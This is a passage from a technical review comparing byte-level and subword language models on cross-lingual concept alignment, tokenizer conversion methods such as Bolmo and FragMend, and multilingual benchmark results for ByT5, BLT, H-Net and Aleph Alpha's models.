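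This evidence is valuable because it concerns what the model uses, not just which vectors are similar. A better vocabulary seems to make both languages use the same neurons more often. Even with the two-language tokenizer, though, English and Arabic shared much less than English and French. Identical answers can't explain this difference, because the test excluded them.

### Earlier alignment, unchanged transfer

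Von Rad and colleagues measured transfer by comparing each bilingual model with a model that had trained on one language only. If $L^{mono}$ is the loss of the German-only model on German text and $L^{bi}$ the loss of a model that has read the same amount of German plus some English, the transfer into German is

$$\frac{L^{mono}-L^{bi}}{L^{mono}}.$$

A positive value means that English helped. These are the averages over the four language pairs after about 11 billion tokens of the language under test:

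| Languages the tokenizer covers | Transfer into the partner language | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

On average, the second language made results slightly worse. French benefited from English, German hardly changed, and Arabic and Chinese got worse. The languages ranked in that order with every tokenizer. The tokenizers differed by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

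The unchanged transfer counts against the idea that earlier alignment improves performance, but the conditions made a benefit hard to find. A model trained on 11 billion tokens of a language may have little left to gain from English, and transfer declined during training before levelling off at around eight to ten billion tokens. Earlier alignment might help more in a language with a hundredth as much text, but none of the models covered one.

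### From larger tokens to single bytes

Ordered by unit size, bytes come before the 419-language tokenizer in the series for 419, 20, five and two languages. A tokenizer with more room for German makes German units larger and brings German closer to English in the number of units per sentence. Bytes make the units smaller in every language, and their effect on the gap in units per sentence depends on the script. In the translations that von Rad and colleagues used, Arabic needs 1.6 times as many bytes as English, and German needs about 1.2 times as many.

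The experiments changed both the number of pieces per word and how evenly the two languages were divided, so they support two opposite predictions. If alignment came earlier because the model had fewer pieces to assemble, a byte-level model without patches should align translations later than even the model with the 419-language tokenizer. If it came earlier because the languages were divided more evenly, bytes could help English and German, which they would divide almost equally. A model with patches of about one word might get both benefits if it learned good boundaries in both languages. Chinese complicates the first prediction, because its alignment fell when the last tokenizer gave it more multi-character units.

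A byte-level version of these models would also differ in more than its input. The tables for reading and writing 65,536 tokens hold about a quarter of each model's 1.09 billion parameters. Without them, the model would either be smaller or have more capacity in its layers, and capacity alone could affect alignment. The results therefore can't replace a test with bytes, but they are a good reference point for one, especially because the checkpoints and code are public.

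### Units that follow the script

Verma and colleagues concluded that subword models organise languages more by script than by linguistic structure. If they are right, shared spelling may matter a great deal for alignment. They looked for units that respond mainly to one language, either neurons in the feed-forward blocks or features from a sparse autoencoder. For each unit, they recorded the share of tokens in each language on which it was active. They then calculated the entropy of these shares across languages, much as Harrasse and colleagues did, but kept the units with the lowest entropy rather than the highest. Among neurons that were active often enough in at least one language, they selected the most language-specific 1 per cent.

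They made this selection separately for sentences in their native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters. The score for overlap was the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For languages written in other scripts, such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese, the overlap was typically below 0.3. Overlap with the units for English was close to zero. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, neuron overlap peaked at roughly 0.3 around layer 9, while sparse-feature overlap stayed low in every layer. The same separation appeared in models with eight and nine billion parameters that could translate the romanized text reasonably well, so a simple inability to process that text does not explain it.

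An overlap of 0.3 is larger than it sounds, since two selections of 100 units with that score share 46 units. "Nearly separate" fairly describes the lower scores, but not those of the neurons in the middle layers, where a shared representation would be most likely to appear.

Shuffling the words of each sentence changed which units were selected much less than changing the script did. In Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages, overlap often exceeded 0.7. Verma and colleagues infer that the units respond more to the form of words than to grammar. The result may be weaker evidence for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which put no spaces between words. If the shuffling split sentences at spaces, it would have left most of the text in order. The inference is safer for Korean and Russian, which use spaces.

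When the researchers replaced the activity of neurons specific to native-script Hindi with its average for English, the model switched to writing English. Switching off the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi text by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. For English text, the figures were 1.12 and 0.95. The units that responded to a language in both scripts carried the most information about its family, grammar and sounds.

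These models contained linguistic structure, and it was strongest in the units that did not depend on script.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, looked at all active features instead of the language-specific ones and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters ("water" is voda or вода), so the script can change while the language stays the same. Karne compared the sparse features active at the last token of each sentence in five Gemma 3 models. On the same overlap score, identical sentences in the two scripts averaged 0.58 and unrelated sentences 0.28. Paraphrases within one script averaged about 0.54, so changing the script made slightly less difference than changing the wording. From the smallest model to the largest, overlap between identical sentences rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while overlap between unrelated ones fell from about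 0.42 to 0.21.

Karne used only 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, but the difference is large. The choice of language also matters, because Serbian speakers use both scripts every day and a model probably sees plenty of text in each, whereas Hindi in the Latin spelling that an automatic converter produces is much rarer. The two studies are compatible if some of a model's units track script and others represent the content of familiar text. In that case, script is a weaker barrier to shared concepts than the experiments with romanized text suggest.

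### Shared spelling or shared meaning

Either could explain the small byte models' lead. Ziegler and colleagues favour spelling as the explanation, because the lead is largest where languages share characters. The word "university" shows how shared spelling could help. English "university", Spanish "universidad", Turkish "üniversite" and Indonesian "universitas" all contain "niversi", so a byte model receives the same seven bytes in each language. If a tokenizer has a separate entry for each word, the token model starts with four unrelated vectors and has to learn from the training sentences that the words are related.

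The scores for individual language pairs support this explanation. Russian and Ukrainian, which have very similar spelling, had the highest byte-model score in the Cyrillic group, at 0.56. The lowest byte-model score in the Latin group was 0.36, more than twice the average across five scripts. Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili belong to different language families, so common ancestry alone can't explain the Latin group's scores. Shared names, numbers and international words such as "university" are the more likely reason.

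Topic classification supports the same conclusion. Token models were far better than byte models at naming the topic of a sentence in every group. Except in the experiment on Chinese alone, token models scored 0.46 to 0.50 and byte models scored 0.26 to 0.30, while uniform guessing would score about 0.14. If bytes gave a small model better access to meaning, byte models should not have scored so much lower on a task that depends on meaning. The result also shows that the token table had learned something useful about words despite being sparsely trained.

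A separate test of how well the bottleneck preserved a sentence's written form gave a result that fits less neatly. Bytes did worst at the greatest width, so their vectors are not simply detailed records of spelling. But matching translations requires only the fragments that the two languages share, and a model can keep those while losing the rest.

Shared form can also make representations more similar when the meanings differ. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual subword models on English and one of six other languages. For each pair, they varied which tokens the two languages shared: all that occurred in both, only the half closest in meaning, only the half furthest apart in meaning, or none. When English and Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili shared only the tokens with different meanings, those tokens had more similar vectors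 in the middle layer than tokens with the same meaning. With no shared tokens, similar meanings still produced more similar vectors, but the effect was much smaller than when the languages shared all the tokens that occurred in both.

Kallini and colleagues note that this overlap is greatest in byte- and character-level models. Such a model receives the English word "pie" and the Spanish "pie", which means "foot", as the same three bytes and must use the context to tell them apart. Shared spelling makes the initial representations of words similar across languages, which is useful for words like "university" but misleading for false friends. It would mostly raise an alignment score for whole sentences, because a pair of translations contains many more matching names and related words than a pair of unrelated sentences does.

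Shared meaning can make the representations of translations somewhat similar even without shared spelling. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language and shared neither text nor parameters. Its score is high when words that are close together in one model have translations that are close together in the other. English and Chinese scored 0.73, compared with 0.24 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. English and Russian scored 0.81 despite their different scripts, close to the 0.83 for English and Spanish.

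But, as with the colour words, a single multilingual model may fail to line up similar arrangements into a shared representation. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a model trained on two copies of English with separate tokens learned similar structures for both but did not match the corresponding words. Shared spellings can provide fixed points for this matching. English and Spanish have thousands of them in bytes, while English and Hindi have little beyond digits, punctuation and the occasional word in Latin letters.

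On present evidence, shared spelling explains most of the byte models' advantage. Byte and token models score almost equally on languages that share little spelling. Byte models scored 0.16 to 0.20 between English, Russian, Arabic and Hindi, more than 30 times chance, so they matched some translations that have almost no letters in common. Numbers and sentence length may explain part of that result, and the token models scored nearly as high.

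A control experiment could settle how much shared spelling contributes by giving each Latin-script language its own byte values for the same letters and retraining the models. "niversi" would then have different codes in Spanish and Turkish, while the text length, the words and the amount of training would stay the same. If the lead over tokens disappeared, spelling would be the cause. If much of it remained, bytes would have some other advantage, perhaps that a small alphabet is easier to learn from 701 sentences.

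The answer also affects how to interpret alignment at different depths. In a pretrained byte-level model, shared spellings could make English and Spanish sentences match in the first layers, before the model has assembled their words. English and Hindi use different scripts, so their sentences would match only once the model represents meaning. Measured alignment could therefore appear several layers later for Hindi than for Spanish, even without a tokenizer vocabulary.

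## Replacing the input side while keeping the rest of the model

If a trained model's middle layers already represent concepts in a form that languages share, developers should be able to test a new way of reading text without training a new model. They could replace the token table with an encoder that reads bytes, then train only the encoder, with the main network's weights frozen, until the middle layers can use its output. If the model then improves at a language whose text the old tokenizer badly fragmented, the input was probably the obstacle.

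This inference has two weaknesses. The encoder is trained on text in the language, and that training alone might explain the improvement. A better score also doesn't show which features the languages share, or whether they share any. An encoder with enough layers could learn to turn a Hindi word into roughly the vector of its English translation, and the score could then improve even if the main network had learned only English.

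### Bolmo

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), into a byte-level model. A single recurrent layer reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor groups them into patches. The vector at the last byte of each patch goes to Olmo 3's transformer, and four more recurrent layers turn the results back into bytes.

In the first stage, the transformer stayed frozen while the new parts trained on 9.8 billion tokens of text, or about 43 billion bytes. Each new part learned to imitate the original model. The boundary predictor learned to split text where Olmo 3's tokenizer does, and soon matched it at more than 99 per cent of bytes. It looks one byte ahead because "flower" should end a patch in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". The decoder learned to give the bytes of each token the same combined probability that Olmo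 3 gives the token.

The encoder learned to produce patch vectors that affect the transformer as token embeddings do. If $p$ stands for the patch vectors, $e$ for the token embeddings and $M_{:4}$ for the first four layers of the frozen transformer, training reduces

$$\mathcal L_{enc}=\lVert M_{:4}(p)-M_{:4}(e)\rVert.$$

Comparing the vectors after four layers worked much better than comparing $p$ and $e$ directly, because two similar vectors can still produce different results in later layers.

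The second stage trained all the weights on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a typical pretraining budget.

The first stage alone shows how well a frozen network can use bytes. In a version based on the smaller OLMo 2 1B, the average score on nine tasks was 55.6 after this stage, compared with 59.3 for the original model. With the tokenizer's exact boundaries instead of the predicted ones, it was 57.9. However, the encoder's vectors were almost identical to the original token embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. The frozen layers therefore received nearly the same input as before, so this result is weak evidence about whether they could use better input.

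This imitation is a serious drawback for badly fragmented languages. If a Hindi word reaches the original model as four tokens, it reaches the converted model as four patches, and the early layers still have to combine them. Kim found that Bwen-8B, the conversion of Qwen3, kept at least 97 per cent of Qwen3's token boundaries in each of 18 heavily fragmented languages. Bolmo also keeps the old vocabulary by adding, at every byte, the embedding of the longest old token that ends there. The last letter of "water" can therefore receive a vector for the whole word, while a Hindi word with no entry of its own gets vectors only for its fragments. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger encoder could generally replace these embeddings.

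Converting a model without copying its boundaries is harder. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), which converts token models into ones like H-Net, identifies the mismatch between fixed token boundaries and learned ones as the central difficulty. But developers could change the boundaries after the first stage. Minixhofer and colleagues trained faster versions of Bolmo by merging neighbouring tokens into longer patches, and quality declined smoothly as the patches grew. Merging only the fragments of Hindi words would directly test whether fragmentation causes the delay. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's predictions of bytes and of boundaries can be altered almost independently, in which case such a test would take little compute.

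### Bolmo's control for extra training

Bolmo has a control that most similar work lacks. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the original Olmo 3 on the same new data, with its tokenizer unchanged:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks in English (CUTE) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| Character tasks in several languages (EXECUTE) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
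| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other multiple-choice questions | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Reading, completion and short answers | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

On EXECUTE, Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher than the original Olmo 3, but a control trained further with the old tokenizer gained 14.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new data, which included about 75 million tokens of English spelling exercises, rather than from the switch to bytes. Most of the loss in mathematics also appeared in the control.

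EXECUTE is the study's only multilingual test, and it measures how well models handle characters, not meaning. The researchers checked how closely the encoder's vectors matched the old embeddings but did not look for concepts shared between languages. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) mentions multilingual systems only as a future use.

One result suggests that the transformer's representations survived the second stage. Ai2 had trained a version of Olmo 3 to follow instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the ordinary Olmo 3's transformer weights from that version's and added the difference to Bolmo's. Without further training, this raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 31.1 to 67.4. The instruction-trained Olmo 3 scored 66.9. If the second stage had greatly reorganised the transformer, adding the difference would probably not have worked.

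### A conversion that broke Chinese first

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tried a more drastic conversion. It reduced the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, mainly the 256 single bytes, and sent every byte through the whole network without patches or an added encoder. All the language model's weights were trainable, so the experiment tests how quickly a network recovers from a new input, not what frozen layers can do.

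The first stage taught the model how bytes form characters, using dictionary exercises and dialogue. English recovered to 0.58 bits per byte within 100 steps. Chinese started at 3.02 and took about 2,000 steps to reach 0.90. The original model had hardly ever received Chinese characters as separate bytes, because its tokenizer had a single token for nearly every one.

At the end of this stage, the model did not give the right Chinese term for any of 12 English terms, although it got 11 or 12 right on the corresponding English tests. After 3,000 steps of the second stage, which used mostly encyclopedia text, it gave all 12 Chinese terms correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge had survived and that only the link between Chinese words and concepts was broken.

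That explanation fits the results, but 12 terms are a small sample, and the failed task required the model to write Chinese, so it may have had trouble producing the characters rather than reading them. The second stage also used over four gigabytes of training text, including more dictionary exercises, so the model could have relearned some of the links from scratch. The comparison was with the original Qwen, which did not receive the same further training, and the evidence comes from the model's answers, not its internal representations.

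### New languages for a frozen network

By its own account, the AI company Inflection came closer to the ideal experiment. In *One Brain, Many Tongues*, Kirdey and Kanavalau adapted BLT to new languages while keeping its global transformer frozen. They trained a separate entropy model for each language and fine-tuned the local encoder and decoder, which together make up about 4 per cent of the model. They also prevented patches from starting in the middle of a character, as could otherwise happen in Hindi or Thai.

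The training text came from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web collection, and the test was Belebele, a set of multiple-choice reading questions available in 122 language variants. Kirdey and Kanavalau report that the adapted modules beat Meta's originals across languages, and that the new entropy models produced fewer patches than Llama 3's tokenizer produced tokens. They don't give scores or name the languages.

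If the result is right, the frozen transformer could already process more of these languages than the original modules let it receive. That would be good evidence that an obstacle lies outside the main network. But the original modules had no further training in these languages, so Inflection's comparison mixes the effect of better patches with the effect of extra training. Retraining only the encoder and decoder, with Meta's entropy model left in place, would separate the two. The account doesn't examine the transformer's internal representations.

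*When Tokenizers Fail* (August 2026) also uses a frozen model. Its front end groups bytes into chunks, as H-Net does, and takes its initial byte embeddings from the frozen model's subword representations. A chunk alignment loss then pulls each chunk's vector towards a precomputed subword target. Part-of-speech labels help the front end learn where to place chunk boundaries. In experiments on six languages, this approach improved part-of-speech tagging by up to 13.3 per cent.

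The training labels and the test cover the same kind of knowledge, so the gain supports byte input only if the comparison model learned from the same labels. Recognising a noun also requires less than representing its meaning. The alignment with subword vectors isn't a finding about the model either, because the training forces it. The method's aims also conflict, since a chunk that exactly matches a poor subword representation has the same faults, but one that departs from it may be harder for the frozen layers to use.

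### KazByte

*KazByte*, published in March 2026, proposes a similar adapter for Kazakh but reports no results, and the entries for its own model in the results table are blank. Kazakh builds long words from many suffixes. In the paper's example, Qwen's tokenizer splits a single verb form meaning "from your act of running" into 10 to 12 tokens.

The plan has two main stages. The first would freeze Qwen2.5-7B and train a byte encoder and decoder of about 304 million parameters on English and Chinese. The second would freeze the encoder and decoder and train only Qwen's attention weights, on five to ten billion tokens of Kazakh. The hypothesis is that the resulting model will match or beat the original Qwen on Kazakh tests.

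This order makes the experiment less informative about the input. The adapter learns no Kazakh in the first stage and can't change in the second. Kazakh uses mainly Cyrillic letters, so the encoder would receive byte sequences it has rarely, if ever, represented. Any success after the second stage would depend on the attention layers learning to handle them. Training the adapter on Kazakh while Qwen stays frozen would better test whether the obstacle is at the input.

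The planned comparisons include the original Qwen and a Qwen with added Kazakh tokens and further training. They leave out the simplest control, training the same attention weights on the same Kazakh text with the original tokenizer. One planned test measures how close the model's internal representations of the same Kazakh text are in Cyrillic and Latin letters, which could help separate the effect of script from that of language.

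### FragMend and vocabulary expansion

A smaller change is to keep the tokenizer and add words to it. Developers usually add the most frequent strings in a language and give each new entry an initial embedding, such as a random vector or the average of its old pieces' embeddings. Tokens2Words, the method of Kaplan and colleagues, instead uses the repetition test described earlier to find words that the model already assembles from pieces, and adds those.

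The method then takes the vector at each new word's last piece, from the earliest layer where the test succeeds. It converts this vector into an embedding with a rotation learned from words that already have embeddings. In effect, the word is already assembled when it enters the first layer.

In the work on Qwen3's fragmentation discussed earlier, Mehta and colleagues extended this method to parts of words and called the result FragMend. If "Lay" emerges while the model is assembling "Layla", it can also become a token and help represent other words. When a piece occurs in several words, it has several candidate vectors. FragMend uses one from a complete word if there is one, and otherwise the one from the earliest layer.

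New tokens can also make fragmentation worse, because the tokenizer applies them before its usual rules. In an example from the paper, adding "elop" splits "development" into four pieces instead of three. FragMend therefore rejects entries shorter than three characters. This filter raised the Gujarati score on Belebele from 55.0 to 68.2.

Mehta and colleagues trained only the new entries' embeddings and froze everything else. They tested seven languages in the Latin script (English, Hungarian, Vietnamese, Scottish Gaelic, Māori, Tok Pisin and Southern Sotho) and seven in other scripts (Persian, Hindi, Serbian, Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese). With only 1,000 text sequences, FragMend found two to three times as many entries as Tokens2Words, and it improved token efficiency by up to a factor of three in languages such as Burmese. In Hindi, Gujarati and Serbian, it saved more tokens than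 Tokens2Words without lowering performance.

The choice of initial embeddings matters most in languages with non-Latin scripts. In several of them, Tokens2Words embeddings beat the alternatives by around 20 points with the same new words and the same further training. In Latin-script languages, averaging the embeddings of the old pieces worked best. Both interpretability methods did badly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, where the model probably has no good representation of the word to recover.

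Compared with the original Qwen3, however, the main benefit is efficiency. Tokens2Words lowered the model's scores for translating from English into six languages with non-Latin scripts, by between 0.5 points in Serbian and 4.4 in Hindi. Mehta and colleagues caution that the metric penalises correct translations that use different words from the reference. Translating from English also tests how well the model writes the new tokens. It used them so much less than it could have that, in most of the languages, the savings when it generated text were less than half of what the new vocabulary allowed.

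These results fit the view that splitting a word into pieces needn't do lasting harm if the model can already assemble it. If using early layers to assemble those words had badly damaged later processing, supplying them whole should have raised scores. But the method selects the words that the model handles most easily. Words that it never assembles stay in pieces, and a better input might help most with those.

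Of the methods discussed here, only Tokens2Words and FragMend use a model's internal representations to decide what to change. Mehta and colleagues used these representations to find words and did not compare meanings between languages. Their models would suit that comparison well because Qwen3's layers are identical before and after the expansion. If a Hindi concept became readable several layers earlier with the new token, the change of input would be the most likely cause.

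### The right control

The most useful comparison of the different inputs comes from Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*. They took three models trained mostly on English and taught them to translate other languages into English. Because the output was always English, improvements had to come mainly from how the models handled the source text.

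They compared the original tokens, an expanded vocabulary, a byte encoder and an encoder for images of text. Each encoder has four layers and produces one vector per word, so the language model doesn't have to assemble words from pieces. Training first fitted the encoder, or the new token embeddings, to a frozen language model. It then tuned both together, with limited changes to the language model. All the versions trained on the same translations. These are the scores on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for the smallest and largest models:

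| Model | Translated from | Original tokens | Expanded vocabulary | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | Hindi | 53.2 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Russian | 53.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Thai | 36.5 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Hindi | 57.3 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Russian | 57.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Thai | 51.1 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 53.1 |

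The token-based model was trained on the same data, so extra training alone can't explain the 10-point gain for bytes in Thai. But the byte encoder added 92 million parameters, about a quarter of the smallest model's size. In the largest model, where this addition is minor, the gain in Thai shrank to 0.9 points. Either the extra capacity mattered a great deal, or the larger model was better at assembling Thai words from tokens. The model with the expanded vocabulary did worst, but its new embeddings started from random values, which Mehta and colleagues' results suggest is a poor choice in these scripts.

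The encoder also needed substantial training before it was useful. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained the smallest model on Ukrainian for 1,000 steps, the byte version scored 19.3 and the token version 38.9. Connecting a new input to an existing model may still take less compute than training a new model.

Because these models had little ability in languages other than English, the encoder may have learned to place a Thai word near its English equivalent. The language model would then need only English concepts, so good translations don't show that it already had features shared between Thai and English.

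To separate the effect of byte input from that of extra training, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same frozen model. One would get a byte encoder, and the other would keep its tokens but gain an encoder of the same size on top of the old embeddings. Both encoders would train on the same Hindi text. If the two versions improved equally, the cause would be the training or the added capacity. Any additional improvement in the byte version would come from the new input. Researchers should train the encoders without translations, so that they have less opportunity to learn a Hindi–English dictionary.

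Keeping the main network frozen would also make the internal comparison easier. Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to find features for concepts such as "water" in the original model, then check whether पानी activates the same features when the model receives it as bytes, and at which layer. This has not yet been measured in the converted models discussed here.

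## Whether byte models narrow gaps in performance and transfer between languages

Most multilingual comparisons of byte-level and subword models report task scores, which are only indirect evidence about shared concepts. A byte-level model may answer more Hindi questions correctly because its layers have more capacity, it trained on more Hindi or it handles unusual spellings better, even if its Hindi concepts form at the same depth as in a subword model. Concepts can also form earlier without improving performance. Von Rad and colleagues found that alignment came earlier but transfer stayed the same.

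A higher score in Hindi doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with English. If the Hindi score rises from 60 to 65 and the English score from 80 to 85, the gap is still 20 points.

### ByT5 and mT5

In 2021, Xue and colleagues compared ByT5 with mT5 on several multilingual tests. Both models are far behind current ones, but they cover about the same hundred languages and have equal parameter counts at each size. Before each test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on labelled examples, which, depending on the setting, were in every test language, in English with translations into the others, or in English only. In WikiAnn, one of the tests, a model must find the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

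| Language of the examples | Test | Small: mT5 / ByT5 | Large: mT5 / ByT5 | XXL: mT5 / ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test language | WikiAnn | 86.4 / 90.6 | 89.7 / 91.8 | 92.2 / 93.7 |
| Every test language | TyDiQA | 75.9 / 82.6 | 85.3 / 87.7 | 88.7 / 89.4 |
| English and translations | XNLI | 75.3 / 76.6 | 84.4 / 82.8 | 87.1 / 85.7 |
| English only | XNLI | 67.5 / 69.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 85.0 / 83.7 |
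| English only | WikiAnn | 50.5 / 57.6 | 58.5 / 62.9 | 69.2 / 67.7 |

When both models were fine-tuned on examples in every language, ByT5 outperformed mT5 at all five sizes. When they were fine-tuned only on English examples (the zero-shot setting), mT5 led on XNLI at the Large size and above, scoring 85.0 to ByT5's 83.7 at XXL.

The zero-shot setting is the most relevant to shared concepts, because the model has to apply what it learned from English examples to other languages. But ByT5's lower score could also mean that it is worse at XNLI in general, and the results with translated examples suggest that this is the main reason. Without the translations, scores fell by 2.1 points for mT5-XXL and 2.0 for ByT5-XXL, and by 7.8 points for mT5-Small and 7.5 for ByT5-Small, so both models transferred what they learned from English about equally well. On WikiAnn, when English examples replaced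 examples in every language, mT5's score fell more at the Small size and ByT5's fell more at the XXL size, so neither model has a consistent advantage in transfer.

ByT5's lead at small sizes probably comes from the greater capacity of its layers. A shortage of training text may also have limited the largest ByT5's performance. In English experiments with BLT, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* found that about 60 bytes of training text per parameter made the best use of a fixed compute budget, whatever the patch size. A model with shorter units therefore needs just as much text. ByT5-XXL trained on about 80 bytes per parameter and mT5-XXL on about 330, while ByT5-Small trained on roughly 3,500 and mT5-Small on roughly 14,000. A fourfold difference probably matters much less when both models have thousands of bytes per parameter. The comparison is rough because BLT has a different design and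 those experiments used a single language.

### Why Khmer grows most

Xue and colleagues found that the performance difference between ByT5-Large and mT5-Large was fairly stable across languages. ByT5 was better in every language on TyDiQA, and mT5 was consistently better on zero-shot XNLI. They had expected languages with many word forms, such as Turkish, to gain most from bytes, but word structure had no clear effect on the difference. Neither did language family, script, number of characters or amount of data.

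The only visible trend was with compression rate, the number of bytes in an average mT5 token. mT5 tended to outperform ByT5 on languages with a high rate, such as Thai and Telugu, and to do worse than ByT5 on those with a low rate, such as Indonesian and Vietnamese.

An mT5 token averages 2.5 bytes in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer, the lowest and highest rates, and ByT5 lengthens a text by the same factor. Khmer's rate is high mostly because its characters take three bytes each, not because mT5's vocabulary is full of whole Khmer words. A nine-byte token holds about three Khmer characters, and a Maltese token holds nearly as many letters.

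A ByT5 training sequence of 1,024 positions therefore has room for about 340 Khmer characters, compared with nearly 1,000 in Maltese. This could explain the trend, either because long sequences may be harder to process or because ByT5 may have trained on too little text in these languages. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because the number of positions was fixed. They do show that any benefit from the extra computation on long codes was too small to make up for these disadvantages.

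### BLT on languages with little text

Pagnoni and colleagues tested translation between English and 27 other languages with two models of eight billion parameters. One was BLT and the other used Llama 3's tokenizer. They trained both on the same dataset with the same amount of computation. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and are averages of the published results for each group of languages:

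| Languages | Into English: Llama 3 tokenizer | Into English: BLT | From English: Llama 3 tokenizer | From English: BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 widely used | 27.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| 8 with fewer resources, Latin script | 14.5 | 15.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 13 with fewer resources, other scripts | 3.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Over all 27 languages, BLT raised the average translation score from 12.1 to 14.0 into English and from 5.9 to 6.4 out of it. The largest gains into English were in languages that subword vocabularies tend to serve worst, such as Bengali (4.7 to 12.7) and Georgian (1.7 to 7.4). This is good evidence that byte input can narrow a gap, because the two models had the same data and training budget. The gap remained very large, though, and a score of 6 means most of the translation doesn't match the reference. Six of the 13 languages gained less than two points.

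The gap also narrowed for translation from English, but about half of the narrowing came from lower scores in the widely used languages. The score for Vietnamese fell from 28.4 to 23.7, and scores for Thai, Arabic and Hindi also fell, while those for German and Italian improved. The four languages whose scores fell all use many letters that take two or three bytes, including the accented vowels of Vietnamese. BLT has to generate more bytes per letter for them, which may explain the lower scores, although six languages are too few to establish a pattern.

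Better translation into English could come from converting names more accurately rather than from better concepts. Names are written differently in Bengali and English, and a model that reads letters can convert them more easily. In a related test by Xue and colleagues, models converted words from Latin letters into the usual scripts of 12 South Asian languages. ByT5-XXL got 9.6 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 16.6 per cent for mT5-XXL. When BLEU scores are below 10, a few more correct names could account for much of a gain.

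*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports similar results for AU-Net, a byte-level model that groups bytes at boundaries its designers specify. Languages with little text benefited most clearly when they resembled a better-resourced relative, but they remained harder for the model to write than to read. These results fit the earlier evidence that bytes help a model use spellings and word parts that languages share. They are weaker evidence that bytes help unrelated languages share concepts.

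### H-Net in Chinese and Aleph Alpha's models in German

H-Net's developers trained it on Chinese text and compared it with a subword model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. As in their English experiments, they matched the amount of text and the computation. These are the results for the H-Net with two rounds of chunking:

| | English: subword | English: H-Net | Chinese: subword | Chinese: H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
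| Bits per byte | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.703 |
| Transformer layers in the main network | 24 | 27 | 15 | 30 |

The loss fell by 2 per cent in English and 5 per cent in Chinese. On a Chinese test of which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose from 59.9 to 66.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Having both measures is useful because *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) cites work by Schaeffer and Koyejo in which bits per byte and task accuracy gave conflicting results.

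However, the Chinese H-Net had twice as many main layers as its baseline. Its chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, compared with 3.6 for the baseline's tokens, so its main network ran less often and could be deeper for the same compute. The English H-Net had only three more main layers than its baseline. The larger gain in Chinese may come from the extra depth that longer chunks allowed. That would still be an advantage of learned chunks, but it wouldn't be evidence that Chinese concepts form sooner. Each model was also trained on only one language, so the experiment can't show whether a multilingual H-Net would handle English and Chinese more equally.

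Aleph Alpha's models did learn two languages together. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with a byte-level model of similar size that the company trained from scratch and with a byte-level conversion of Llama 3.1 itself. Scores are in per cent, English first and German second:

| Test | Trained from scratch | Converted | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
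| Knowledge (MMLU) | 66.5 / 61.8 | 65.7 / 58.8 | 67.0 / 57.7 |
| Science (ARC Challenge) | 63.5 / 59.1 | 62.1 / 53.7 | 58.0 / 47.4 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 82.6 / 68.7 | 79.3 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 61.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.2 / 47.5 | 59.7 / 44.1 | 56.6 / 41.5 |

On these four tests, German trails English by an average of 13.8 points in Llama, 11.1 in the converted model and 9.2 in the model trained from scratch. The byte-level models' main network also runs much less often on German text than Llama does, because it processes whole words. On the science questions, German words average 6.6 bytes, compared with 3.7 for Llama's German tokens. The difference is smaller in English, where words average 5.5 bytes and Llama's tokens average 4.9.

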